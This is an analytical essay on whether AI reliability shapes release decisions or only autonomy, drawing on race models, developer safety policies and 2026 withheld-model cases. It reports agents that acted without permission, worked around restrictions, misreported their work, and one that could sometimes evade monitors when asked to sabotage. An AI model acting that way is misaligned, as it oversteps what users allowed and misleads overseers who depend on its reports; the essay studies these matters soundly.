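# Does reliability decide whether AI systems are released, or only how much autonomy they are given?

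## What are the two decisions, and why does it matter which one reliability affects?

An AI agent is a language model connected to software tools, so it can edit files, run programs and send messages as well as answer questions. Agents make mistakes, and the people who build, buy and oversee them have to decide what to do about that. Suppose a coding agent gets nine tasks in ten right. Its developer could withhold it, or could sell it and either require a person to approve every action or let it change the customer's code without approval. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) use the same success rate in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* to argue that such an agent may be a useful assistant but still be unacceptable working alone.

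Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can choose how much it does without their approval. Claude Code Docs' *Choose a permission mode* lists six modes. In Manual mode, the agent asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. In the least restrictive mode, it runs almost everything without asking. The same model can be used in both, so whether it is "reliable enough" depends on whether the decision is about release or autonomy. It may be reliable enough to sell but not nearly reliable enough to run unsupervised.

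### Whether, and how much

Economists who study work separate the same two decisions, whether to work at all and how much to work. Suppose 600 adults in a town have jobs and each works 35 hours a week, for a total of 21,000 hours. That total can rise by a tenth if 60 more people take jobs at the same hours, or if the original 600 each work three and a half hours longer. Economists call the number of people working the extensive margin and the hours per worker the intensive margin. Cheaper childcare mainly affects the first, by bringing in parents who had stayed at home, while better overtime pay mainly affects the second, by getting people who already have jobs to work longer. An official who looked only at total hours could not tell which policy had worked.

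For AI, the extensive margin, or release margin, is whether and when people outside the developer can use a system. The intensive margin, or autonomy margin, is how much authority, access and unsupervised work the system gets once it is in use. Autonomy here means the share or length of a system's work that no person checks before it takes effect.

The analogy fails for models used only inside the company that built them. A person without a job works no hours, but such a model may be running around the clock. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) lists powers that developers can give an internal model and would never give a customer's copy, including write access to experimental code and the ability to launch training runs. An unreleased model could therefore have more autonomy than any released one.

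### What counts as reliability

Reliability is how dependably a system does what it was asked, within its instructions, across repeated runs and changed conditions. Rabanser and colleagues draw on aviation and nuclear engineering to divide it into four parts they can measure. Consistency is whether the agent gets the same result when it repeats a task. Robustness is whether it still works when a tool fails, a data format changes or a customer writes "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription". Predictability is whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate. Safety, in their narrow sense, is how much damage a failure does.

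Their measure of consistency shows why a success rate is not enough. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability *p*, its consistency on that task is (2*p* − 1)², and its overall consistency is the average across tasks. Two agents can both score 90% but differ in consistency. If one always succeeds at the same 90 tasks in 100 and always fails at the other ten, *p* is always 1 or 0 and its consistency is 1. If the other has a 90% chance at every task, its consistency is 0.8², or 0.64. An owner can learn which ten tasks not to give the first agent, but has to check everything the second one does.

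Capability is what a system can do, and it can improve much faster than reliability. Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task in two test sets. Accuracy rose a good deal over that period but reliability rose only a little, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The evidence is narrow, since one of the test sets has only 26 usable tasks. The newest OpenAI model they tested was GPT-5.5, which predates the GPT-6 series, so the gap may have closed somewhat. Rabanser and colleagues grant that a model capable enough to reach 100% accuracy would also be reliable, but no model they tested was near that on realistic work.

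Resistance to misuse is separate from reliability because it concerns users who want to cause harm. A perfectly reliable system without that resistance would help a poisoner. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* (2026) describes the defences, which include filtering dangerous material out of training data and controlling who gets access. Security is also separate. It concerns whether thieves can copy the model, and whether attackers can break into the systems around it or take control of it through instructions planted in something it reads. Rabanser and colleagues leave deliberate attacks out of their measurements.

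Developers have held models back on all four grounds, which makes the record hard to interpret. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model whose dangerous capabilities reach a "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. The delay is due to capability, but mostly because of what a malicious user could do with it. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says Upcoming Model Is So Capable It Requires Stronger Guardrails* (2026) reported such a case in September. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* had cited a security incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face and early evidence that the coming Astra model might reach the company's top threshold for cyberattack skills. Neither account mentions ordinary unreliability. When OpenAI then halted the roll-out of a new model, the headline on Science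 Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* gave the reason as "safety concerns", which could mean any of the four.

### Release comes in stages

A model usually goes from internal use by the developer's staff, perhaps through limited release to selected customers or for selected uses, to general release. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) lists six finer levels: fully closed, staged, hosted, cloud access, downloadable and fully open. The steps differ in whether the developer can reverse them, since it can cut off a customer who reaches the model through its servers but cannot recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded.

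Availability also doesn't determine who ends up using a system. *Beyond Release* (2025) distinguishes release, meaning what is available and to whom, from access, which also depends on whether people have the resources and skill to use the system. For example, few people can use a free model that needs a rack of expensive chips, even if it has been released to everyone.

Developers can use a model internally for a short time before releasing it, or keep it internal permanently. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) cites Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as models that the companies appear to have used themselves before selling them. Definitions of internal deployment vary. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, include any model that does privileged work inside the company, such as research or training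 other models, even if customers can buy it too. More commonly, the term means use by the developer alone, and this narrower meaning is the one that matters for the decision whether to release a model.

Access can be limited even at this first stage. In July 2026 OpenAI described a model built to work alone for very long periods, which had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. During limited, monitored use inside the company, staff saw unwanted behaviour that existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused internal use and later restored it with limits (Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures*). This is about as close as the record comes to a pure reliability problem, in which a capable system does things its users did not want. It affected a decision made before any customer was involved.

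### Autonomy has parts

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, treat autonomy as a design decision that need not follow capability, and grade it by what is left for the user to do: operate the agent, collaborate with it, advise it, approve its weightier actions, or merely watch. A single scale is handy but hides a good deal. A person who hands work to an agent is setting several things at once:

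- which actions it may take without permission;
- which data and tools it can reach;
- how many steps it takes between checks;
- whether anyone can undo what it does.

An agent's freedom and the damage it can do can vary separately. The Claude Code manual recommends the loosest permission mode only for isolated containers and virtual machines, which are sealed-off computing environments. There the agent may do nearly anything, but it can affect almost nothing of value. An agent that takes one step at a time but can send money from a company's account nominally has less freedom, yet it can do far more damage. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) put particular weight on reversibility, since an email can be discarded only before it is sent, and on how easily someone can verify the result.

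*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes two systems at the oil company ExxonMobil, each rated separately for what it can do and what the company allows it to do. One agent finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It could pursue the whole job from a stated goal, but a supervisor approves the consequential actions because a careless repair can corrupt other data. The other reads field reports and helps engineers choose equipment. It could carry out tasks under supervision, but it only gives advice because nobody can undo a wrong choice once the equipment is in a well. Under this procedure, the company refuses to deploy only the rare application that is too risky even with a person in full control. For every other application, it decides how much autonomy to allow. The company designed the procedure for its own use, so the two cases are illustrations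 and not evidence of what firms generally do. Tight limits on autonomy are common, however. In a 2025 survey reported in *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026), 68% of deployed agents ran at most ten steps before a person stepped in.

### Who decides

The developer makes the release decision, at least by default. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and the company's leadership can accept or reject its advice. The developer also influences autonomy after the sale through the product's initial settings. An organisation such as ExxonMobil then decides whether to adopt the released product and limits what its agents may do. Individual users choose how much autonomy to allow within those limits, often many times a day.

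Governments can influence either decision. Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*, reported in June that the Trump administration had asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with approval customer by customer. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) would go further and have regulators administer the tiers of access instead of developers. The same failure rate can matter very differently to each party, because a developer worries about its reputation across millions of users, while a programmer worries about one repository that has a backup.

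### Two rival claims

One view holds that competition makes release inevitable. A developer that waits for a more dependable model loses customers to rivals, so models come out on roughly the same date whether or not they are reliable. On this view, reliability research changes only how safely people use the models and how far they trust them. Some evidence supports this. Rabanser and colleagues note that coding assistants spread widely despite imperfect reliability, because a person reviews the output. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rival laboratories, and that agreement might be hard to reach. A company would have less need to coordinate if it could pause alone without losing customers.

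The opposing view is that reliability work makes release possible. Customers won't buy an agent that loses orders or deletes databases, and developers don't want to be associated with one, so unreliable systems aren't released until they are fixed. Rabanser and colleagues come close to this view when they call reliability "a hard prerequisite for deployment", but they are referring to automation, where no person checks the agent's work before it takes effect. A model that is too unreliable to work unattended can already be on sale as an assistant. In that case, making it more reliable changes how much autonomy it is given but doesn't affect its release. The opposing view is strongest for products that have no supervised version worth selling, such as a telephone agent, which would be of little use if a person had to approve every sentence.

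Which decision reliability affects can determine whether working on it does good or harm. Suppose research cuts a system's failures from 10 to 5 per 100 unreviewed tasks. If the system would have been sold anyway, and people use it just as much as before, the research prevents 5 failures per 100 tasks. If the higher failure rate had kept it off the market and the research leads to its release, the public goes from no failures to 5 per 100 tasks, but gains 95 successfully completed tasks. Whether the public is better off then depends on how much harm the failures do. A researcher who thinks the system would be dangerous in wide use has a reason to work on something else. An outsider may also have less to add in this case, because a developer that can't sell its system until the problem is fixed will probably pay for the fix itself.

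The strongest evidence that reliability decides release would be a developer that held back a finished model only because it was unreliable, while a rival sold something comparable, and released it once the fault was fixed. Such cases would count heavily against the view that release is inevitable, especially if the delay lasted years rather than weeks. Evidence that reliability affects only autonomy would be developers that knew a model's failure rate, released it on schedule and added approval prompts.

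Counting withheld models would not show whether reliability decides release, because developers withhold models for mixed reasons and may keep even a reliable model to themselves because it is worth more to them that way. In the interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 participants who clearly addressed the question expected laboratories to keep models capable of AI research internal, and only a fifth expected public release. Twenty people's expectations are weak evidence, but the possibility is a problem for both views, since competition would then be a reason to withhold a model and better reliability would not lead to its release.

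Changes in autonomy are easier to see because they happen to products already on sale. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced that on several plans the agent would start in a mode where a second model, instead of the user, reviews its actions. This gave the agent much more autonomy without a new release. It is weaker evidence that the agent itself had become more reliable, since Anthropic argued partly that the new arrangement catches more dangerous commands.

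## Does competition settle whether and when a system is released?

The view that competition makes release inevitable rests on the claim that a developer can lose by delaying a model even when it knows the delay would be good overall. A developer that holds a model back to fix it bears the whole cost of waiting, in lost sales and in customers who may never return, but gets only part of the benefit. Much of the harm from an unreliable model falls on customers and on people who never bought it, and the developer loses nothing from that harm unless somebody sues or stops buying. Waiting may not even prevent the harm, because customers may buy a rival's model that is no better.

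### Two firms and one release date

Suppose two firms have each finished a model that fails too often. Each can release it now or spend six months fixing it. Sales over the period total $100 million. If both firms release at the same time, early or late, they get $50 million each. If only one releases early, it gets $80 million and the other gets $20 million.

Each early release also does 50 of harm. The firm responsible bears 10 of that in refunds and lost reputation. The other firm bears 10 because buyers become warier of all AI products, and the public bears the remaining 30. A fixed model does no harm. The firms' payoffs are then:

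| | Firm B waits | Firm B releases early |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A waits** | A gets 50, B gets 50 | A gets 10, B gets 70 |
| **Firm A releases early** | A gets 70, B gets 10 | A gets 30, B gets 30 |

If B waits, A gets 70 by releasing early and 50 by waiting. If B releases early, A gets 30 by doing the same and 10 by waiting. A does better by releasing early in both cases, and B faces the same choice. So both release early and get 30 each, although each would have got 50 if both had waited. The public loses 60. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

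Now suppose courts make each firm pay for the harm its model does to the public, so that an early release costs the firm 40 instead of 10. Each firm then does better by waiting, whatever its rival does. If the rival waits, the firm gets 50 by waiting too and 40 by releasing early. If the rival releases early, the firm gets 10 by waiting and nothing by releasing early.

Customers can have the same effect without courts. Suppose they dislike failures so much that the only firm to release early gets 55 of the sales instead of 80. After its own costs it has 45, so it would have done better to wait.

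In this example, a firm gains by releasing early only if the extra sales exceed the cost of the harm that the firm itself pays for. In the original table, the extra sales are 30 and the cost is 10, so the firm gains. It no longer gains if liability raises the cost to 40, or if demanding customers cut the extra sales to 5. Harm to the public affects the decision only if somebody makes the firm pay for it. The firm can't prevent harm from the rival's model, so that harm doesn't affect the decision.

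Reliability research can therefore bring release forward if firms pay for failures, but it makes no difference to release if they don't. Suppose research halves the harm that each unfixed model does. In the original table, both firms still release early, and the public loses 30 instead of 60. With liability, the cost to a firm of its own early release falls from 40 to 20, which is less than the 30 it gains in sales, so both firms release early instead of waiting.

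### A race between people in a laboratory

The table leaves out that real developers meet repeatedly and can react to each other. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) studied repeated choices of this kind by pairing people recruited online and asking each to play a company developing a technology. Their main analysis covers 338 participants.

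In every round, each player chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward one step, while Unsafe moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize of 100 units, far more than the 0.6 to 2.4 units that a single round paid. But a winner who had chosen Unsafe could lose everything, with a probability equal to the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. With a maximum of 60%, for example, a winner who had chosen Unsafe half the time had a 30% chance of ending with nothing.

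The predictions that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance failed. Participants were no more careful when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, and their taste for risk, measured with separate gambles, didn't predict what they chose. Unsafe choices were more common in a group added later with a maximum of 10%. (One figure caption has this the wrong way round, but the test statistics and the discussion agree on the direction.)

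The rival's last move mattered more. In the simpler regressions, the odds that a participant chose Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high if the rival had just chosen it. The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead cut their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, so players who were behind took more risks. That estimate is barely significant at the 5% level in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, those further ahead were if anything more likely to choose it again. In a further regression, of the type registered in advance, neither the rival's last move nor the lead is significant at the 5% level.

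It is doubtful how far this result carries over to firms. Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much more safely people would have acted without one. Participants chose how to develop a technology but did not choose when to release it. They also bore all the risk they took, whereas an AI developer can leave much of the harm to others, which would presumably make it more reckless. But a company also has regulators, a reputation to protect and years to think, which may make it more cautious. The experiment is modest evidence that people respond to a rival's recklessness by becoming reckless themselves, but it gives little indication of how strong this effect would be among company executives.

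### When the race models predict less safety

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models developers that buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. Better performance raises a developer's chance of winning the race, and more safety lowers the chance of a disaster that harms everyone. Performance is *p* = *B* · *X*ₚ^β and safety is *s* = *A* · *X*ₛ^α · *p*^(−θ), where *X*ₚ and *X*ₛ are the computing power spent on each and *s* is the odds that the developer causes no disaster. *A* and *B* measure how productive the spending is, and α and β measure how fast the results grow with it. The key parameter, θ, measures how much harder a system becomes to make safe as its performance improves.

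When computing power gets cheaper, developers buy more of it for both purposes. If a developer doubles both amounts, its safety is multiplied by 2^(α − θβ). With α and β at 0.5 and θ at 2, safety falls by 29%, even though the developer is using twice as much computing power for safety. With θ at 0.5, safety rises by 19%. So for identical developers, more expensive computing power makes a disaster less likely only if θ is greater than α/β.

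A rival's lead matters for the same reason. If θ is high, helping a weaker developer catch up makes both cut corners, and it is safer to subsidise the more productive one. A small subsidy to one developer can reduce safety, but a large enough subsidy can make a disaster as unlikely as desired, because the favoured developer no longer has to worry about losing. If θ is low or negative, developers stay safe even in close competition. Jensen and colleagues also find that subsidising a developer that is only somewhat more cautious than its rivals often reduces safety, and that the subsidy reliably helps only if the developer is much more cautious.

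*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), models how hostility affects two states racing to deploy a risky technology. Each can deploy now or wait until it understands the technology better. If the states are only moderately hostile, or if one is far behind, the one behind waits unless it catches up, so a wide gap is safer than a close race. If they are very hostile and nearly equal in capability, the one behind cuts corners to overtake, and the shared risk falls if it catches up. Greater hostility never reduces the risk in this model. For companies, the closest equivalent to hostility is probably how much a developer loses by coming second. A firm with other profitable products can absorb that loss more easily than one about to run out of money.

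Both papers are theoretical and are about disasters that hurt every competitor. Such disasters give a developer a stronger reason for care than routine failures do. The papers still give reason to doubt that more competition always means less safety. Their predictions depend on how much a developer must give up for safety, how far apart the competitors are and how badly each wants to win.

### What developers promise if rivals go ahead

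OpenAI and Anthropic both have provisions about competitors in their safety policies. Under the 15 April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI may "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" that it requires if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capabilities and without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm the facts rigorously and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It could then lower its safeguards, but it must announce the change and keep them "more protective than the other AI developer".

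Rivals can affect a release even if OpenAI never invokes the clause. When its Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it also considers the risk that other companies' models already create.

In May 2026, OpenAI still described the framework as the foundation of its approach. In August it said it would revise the framework, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewriting had begun. The revision may change or remove the 2025 competitor clause.

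Anthropic has changed its position more. Its original policy of September 2023 committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic replaced that policy on 24 February 2026. An Anthropic executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

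Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective from 8 July, separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. It says of the recommendations, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The reasoning is similar to that behind the two-firm table. If one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its influence.

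The firmest promises to delay, made by Anthropic, now depend on what competitors do. They cover "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff or double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that nobody else soon will, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. If all competitors with such models can make that argument, Anthropic will delay until its own precautions are at least as good. If a competitor with weak safeguards is level or ahead, which is when competitive pressure is strongest, Anthropic does not promise to delay and says only that it would "strongly consider" a pause.

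A promise to wait if the other firm waits could solve the problem in the two-firm table. If A knows that B will do whatever A does, A is choosing between 50 and 30, so it waits. But this works only if each firm knows what the other is doing, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether its conditions apply.

The evidence from Google DeepMind is a public remark rather than a written policy. Semafor reported that the company's chief executive, like Anthropic's, had suggested that no AI company could slow development alone without regulators.

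These clauses show that developers expect pressure from rivals and want room to respond, but not that the pressure has decided a release. According to Anthropic's policy, the situation the company fears, in which a careful developer pauses and careless ones overtake it, has not yet arisen. Developers have also slowed down since. OpenAI temporarily slowed the scaling of its models in August 2026, and Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models in November, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Both companies want rules or agreements that would slow their rivals too, much as firms in the two-firm table would. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for collective action among developers and government measures to change their incentives. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has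 proposed legislation that includes speed limits on AI that improves itself.

### Reliability as something customers buy

So far reliability has mostly appeared as a cost, but customers may be willing to pay for it. Jensen and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, which few people would buy unless they were both safe and good at driving. In their model this corresponds to a low or negative θ, where a developer has to make its product safe to win, so competition raises safety.

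In the same example, the trade-off between usefulness and safety returns when the manufacturer decides how much autonomy to give the car. Letting it drive itself on city streets as well as highways makes it more useful but also more dangerous. Buyers might therefore keep an unsafe car off the market but still push the manufacturer of a safe one to give it more autonomy.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that competition can also spread good practices between developers, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few have done so, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. Amodei is an interested party, and his account is mainly about competition for staff. He says only that something similar sometimes happens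 with customers, and he accepts that commercial competition also drives a race to the bottom.

Customers' demand for reliability has limits. A bank will pay for an agent that doesn't lose the bank's money, but it has less reason to pay for one that avoids harming third parties. It also has to be able to tell a reliable agent from an unreliable one before buying. Reliability lagged behind accuracy in tests by Rabanser and colleagues, which covered a period of intense competition. That is discouraging, but it could be because reliability is harder to improve rather than because demand was lacking.

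Even strong demand for reliability does not necessarily delay a release if the developer can sell a supervised version in the meantime, as with coding agents. Competition would then improve reliability and increase autonomy without changing the first release date.

### Do safety findings slow only careful developers?

If caution is optional and slows developers down, research that gives them new reasons for caution might make an AI catastrophe more likely. *Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes this argument ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of such a catastrophe). It assumes that developers with more capable AI improve it faster, and that developers with higher safety standards improve it more slowly. Without regulation, cautious developers would adopt new safety findings and slow down,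 while reckless ones would ignore them and pull ahead. The leading developer would then be more likely to be reckless than if the research had never been done.

In the two-firm table, suppose a new study persuades firm A, but not firm B, to count harm to the public as if it were harm to A. A now waits and B releases early. With one early release instead of two, the public loses 30 instead of 60, or 48 if harm grows with sales, because B now serves most of the market. The study therefore reduces harm at first. It increases harm overall only if B turns its extra sales into a lasting lead and is then equally careless with more dangerous models. That could happen in an industry where today's models help to build the next ones, but A also returns after six months with a better product.

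The argument also assumes that reckless developers have no use for the findings. That is plausible for a three-month safety test with no benefit customers can see, but much less plausible for a technique that stops an agent from deleting files, because customers will pay for that and reckless developers want the revenue too. Much reliability research produces techniques like this, so the argument applies to it less than to research that only gives developers reasons to delay a release.

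A's decision to wait could also make B slightly more likely to wait. In the race experiment, participants were less likely to choose Unsafe after a rival had chosen Safe.

In its revised policy, Anthropic accepts part of the argument, warning that careful developers could fall behind. But it responded by making its promise to pause conditional, which protects its position in the race by allowing it to be less careful. The events of 2026 fit the argument only partly. A security incident and worrying early evidence about its own model led OpenAI to slow down, even though a competitor clause in its policy already allowed it to relax its safeguards. A harder test of the argument will be whether less cautious developers gain a lasting lead from the slowdowns at OpenAI and Anthropic.

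## When has unreliability stopped a release?

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. This is the closest case in 2026 to a developer withholding a model because it was unreliable. OpenAI withheld it despite having competitors, and even though it was more capable than GPT-6 Astra, the flagship it was meant to replace, so competition does not make release inevitable.

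### What OpenAI found in GPT-6.1 Astra

*OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), a *Wall Street Journal* article, reports that OpenAI decided not to release a model that wrote better than its earlier ones and was better at finishing hard tasks without help. In OpenAI's tests, the model behaved worse than earlier ones. It went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe. It also misreported what it had and hadn't done, so users could not always trust its account. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff that the model wasn't reliable enough to release safely.

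In her fullest statement, reported in Geo News' *OpenAI scraps planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns* (2026), Jain said the model had improved on "laziness" but "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its scope and authorisation, or for how it told users about the work it had done. Kobie's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* (2026) quotes her describing a trade-off between these qualities. Suppose an agent is updating a customer database and its password stops working. A lazy agent gives up even though the new password is in its instructions, while an overeager one uses an administrator's password it finds in another file. Training an agent to persist makes it more useful, but may also teach it to get round obstacles that somebody put there on purpose.

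The problem that led OpenAI to delay its model was mostly one of reliability. The agent did things its user had not asked for and gave a false account of them, and nobody had to attack or misuse it for this to happen. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, called it a security problem, while other reporters wrote of safety, alignment or deception.

### Why tighter permissions may not have been enough

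OpenAI could have sold GPT-6.1 Astra with less autonomy, for example by making it ask before every action outside the user's own files. It had taken a similar approach with GPT-6 Astra a few weeks earlier. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company knew when it released that model on 3 September that it did not behave perfectly, and began monitoring all of the model's tool use for customers, which took significant computing power. This is roughly what a developer would do if reliability affected only how much supervision a model gets.

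In a simulation using more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6.1 Astra, however, behaved worse than its predecessor. OpenAI may therefore be requiring each new model to behave about as well as the one before it, rather than to beat a fixed failure rate.

Tighter permissions would also have removed much of the reason to buy the model, since its main advantage was that it could do more by itself. A version that stopped for approval at every step would have had to compete with GPT-6 Astra, which stayed on sale, and with GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper model that OpenAI launched the next day (Schenck, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Sol with Astra-like performance on a budget*). OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* advertised Sol as nearly matching GPT-6 Astra at a fifth of the price.

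Misreporting is a particular problem because it weakens supervision. If an agent fails at 10 tasks in 100 but reports only five of the failures, a user will miss the other five unless they also check the 95 tasks reported as successful. Software can stop an agent from sending a payment whatever the agent reports, but a user who approves finished work based on the agent's summary doesn't have that protection.

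Automatic monitoring was not a reliable fix either. OpenAI's monitors rely partly on a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. The company had already found that GPT-6 Astra could sometimes evade these monitors when testers asked it to carry out sabotage.

Another possibility was limited release. Kobie notes that Anthropic had offered its Claude Mythos model only to approved organisations. Choosing customers carefully is a good defence against misuse, but an agent that exceeds its instructions will do so for honest customers too. Limited release would still have had some value, because expert customers could have watched the agent more closely and reported what went wrong.

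These explanations are inferences from the product and its faults, and OpenAI's reputation may have mattered as much. According to Kobie, the company had recently admitted that its agents had breached an Australian health statistics site and US government websites, and had leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users. OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models the week before, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the day after, according to Beaumont. Without these events, OpenAI might have released the same model with more approval prompts.

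### Does a delay of seven weeks count?

Reporters disagreed about whether OpenAI had cancelled the model or postponed it. Zeff wrote that the company was scrapping the release and would work on the safety of future models. Beaumont called it a delay, and Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*, thought that a later launch was still possible. Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, reported that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. It replaced GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had confirmed dropping 50 days earlier.

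Customers waited less than 50 extra days for a new Astra model, because GPT-6.1 Astra would not have come out on 28 September. An October launch would have come 28 to 58 days after GPT-6 Astra's. Customers got a new Astra model after 75 days, so the decision delayed it by 17 to 47 days. They could use GPT-6 Astra throughout.

The successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, still had some similar faults. OpenAI's system card, the safety document published with a model, reports that it did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. But it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported its work, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz's (2026) commentary on the card. For example, it might not mention that a missing file had blocked part of a task. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* adds that the model took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, and that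 new instructions in Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduce the omissions.

Poor reporting helped to stop GPT-6.1 Astra in September, but in November OpenAI released another model that was worse than GPT-6 Astra at reporting obstacles, and dealt with the fault through the product's instructions. GPT-6.1 Astra may have been much worse than the November model, but OpenAI compared the new model with GPT-6 Astra, which doesn't show how far it had improved on the withheld one. Still, if OpenAI does use a relative standard, it evidently tolerates some backsliding. Mowshowitz thinks GPT-6 Astra was already badly aligned. He argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because models are getting better at recognising tests and the work is getting harder.

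The case shows that a model's behavior can change its release date, but it doesn't rule out that customers will get a more capable model within weeks, whatever happens to any one version. A seven-week delay can still prevent harm, since an agent with millions of users can do a lot of damage in that time. But such a short delay is poor evidence that unreliability can keep a level of capability off the market.

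Giving up the release also probably meant losing few sales, because GPT-6 Astra was less than four weeks old and the new version was only slightly better. Another incident, however, could have been very expensive. A much harder test of whether unreliability stops a release would be a developer whose best product had fallen behind a rival's and whose only replacement was unreliable.

### A similar fault at Anthropic

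Anthropic handled a similar fault very differently in October. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), it reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping, much as GPT-6.1 Astra went ahead without permission. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic took two months to detect and report this, which the police called "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

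Although Anthropic judged that the incidents had done minimal harm, it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The suspension reduced what the models could do unsupervised in those tests and left the access of customers' agents unchanged.

Cutting access had relatively small downsides in this setting, because a developer can often test an agent on a copy of a website, whereas a customer who wants an agent to book flights needs the real one. Still, Anthropic may learn less about how its models behave on the live internet, where customers will use them.

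Problems found before launch are also more likely to change a release decision than the same problems found a month later. Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra broke nothing that customers had built, because they had never had access to it. Withdrawing a model already on sale disrupts every business that relies on it, so a developer has a strong reason to try restrictions first.

### Delays for other reasons

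Several other interruptions in 2026 had little to do with reliability. In August, for example, OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra because the model might be skilled at cyberattacks. The company announced on 7 August that it was expanding its safety testing and pausing internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). Three days later, Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI still intended to release the model eventually.

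OpenAI released the model 27 days after the first announcement. By then OpenAI had concluded that the model did reach its Critical level, meaning that with the right tools it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. This capability delayed the release while OpenAI strengthened its safeguards, but didn't prevent it. Reliability also mattered, because the safeguards covered attacks the model might make unprompted as well as those a user might request.

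Anthropic's pause on the general release of new frontier models, which Amodei announced on 30 November, more clearly has a reason other than unreliability. It will last until the company's filters against misuse improve, so a more reliable model would not end it sooner.

In the same essay, Amodei said that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, until January. The delay was meant to improve security and alignment, and no incident had prompted it. Alignment overlaps with reliability, since it includes whether a model follows its instructions. But this was not a decision about release, because the model had not yet been trained.

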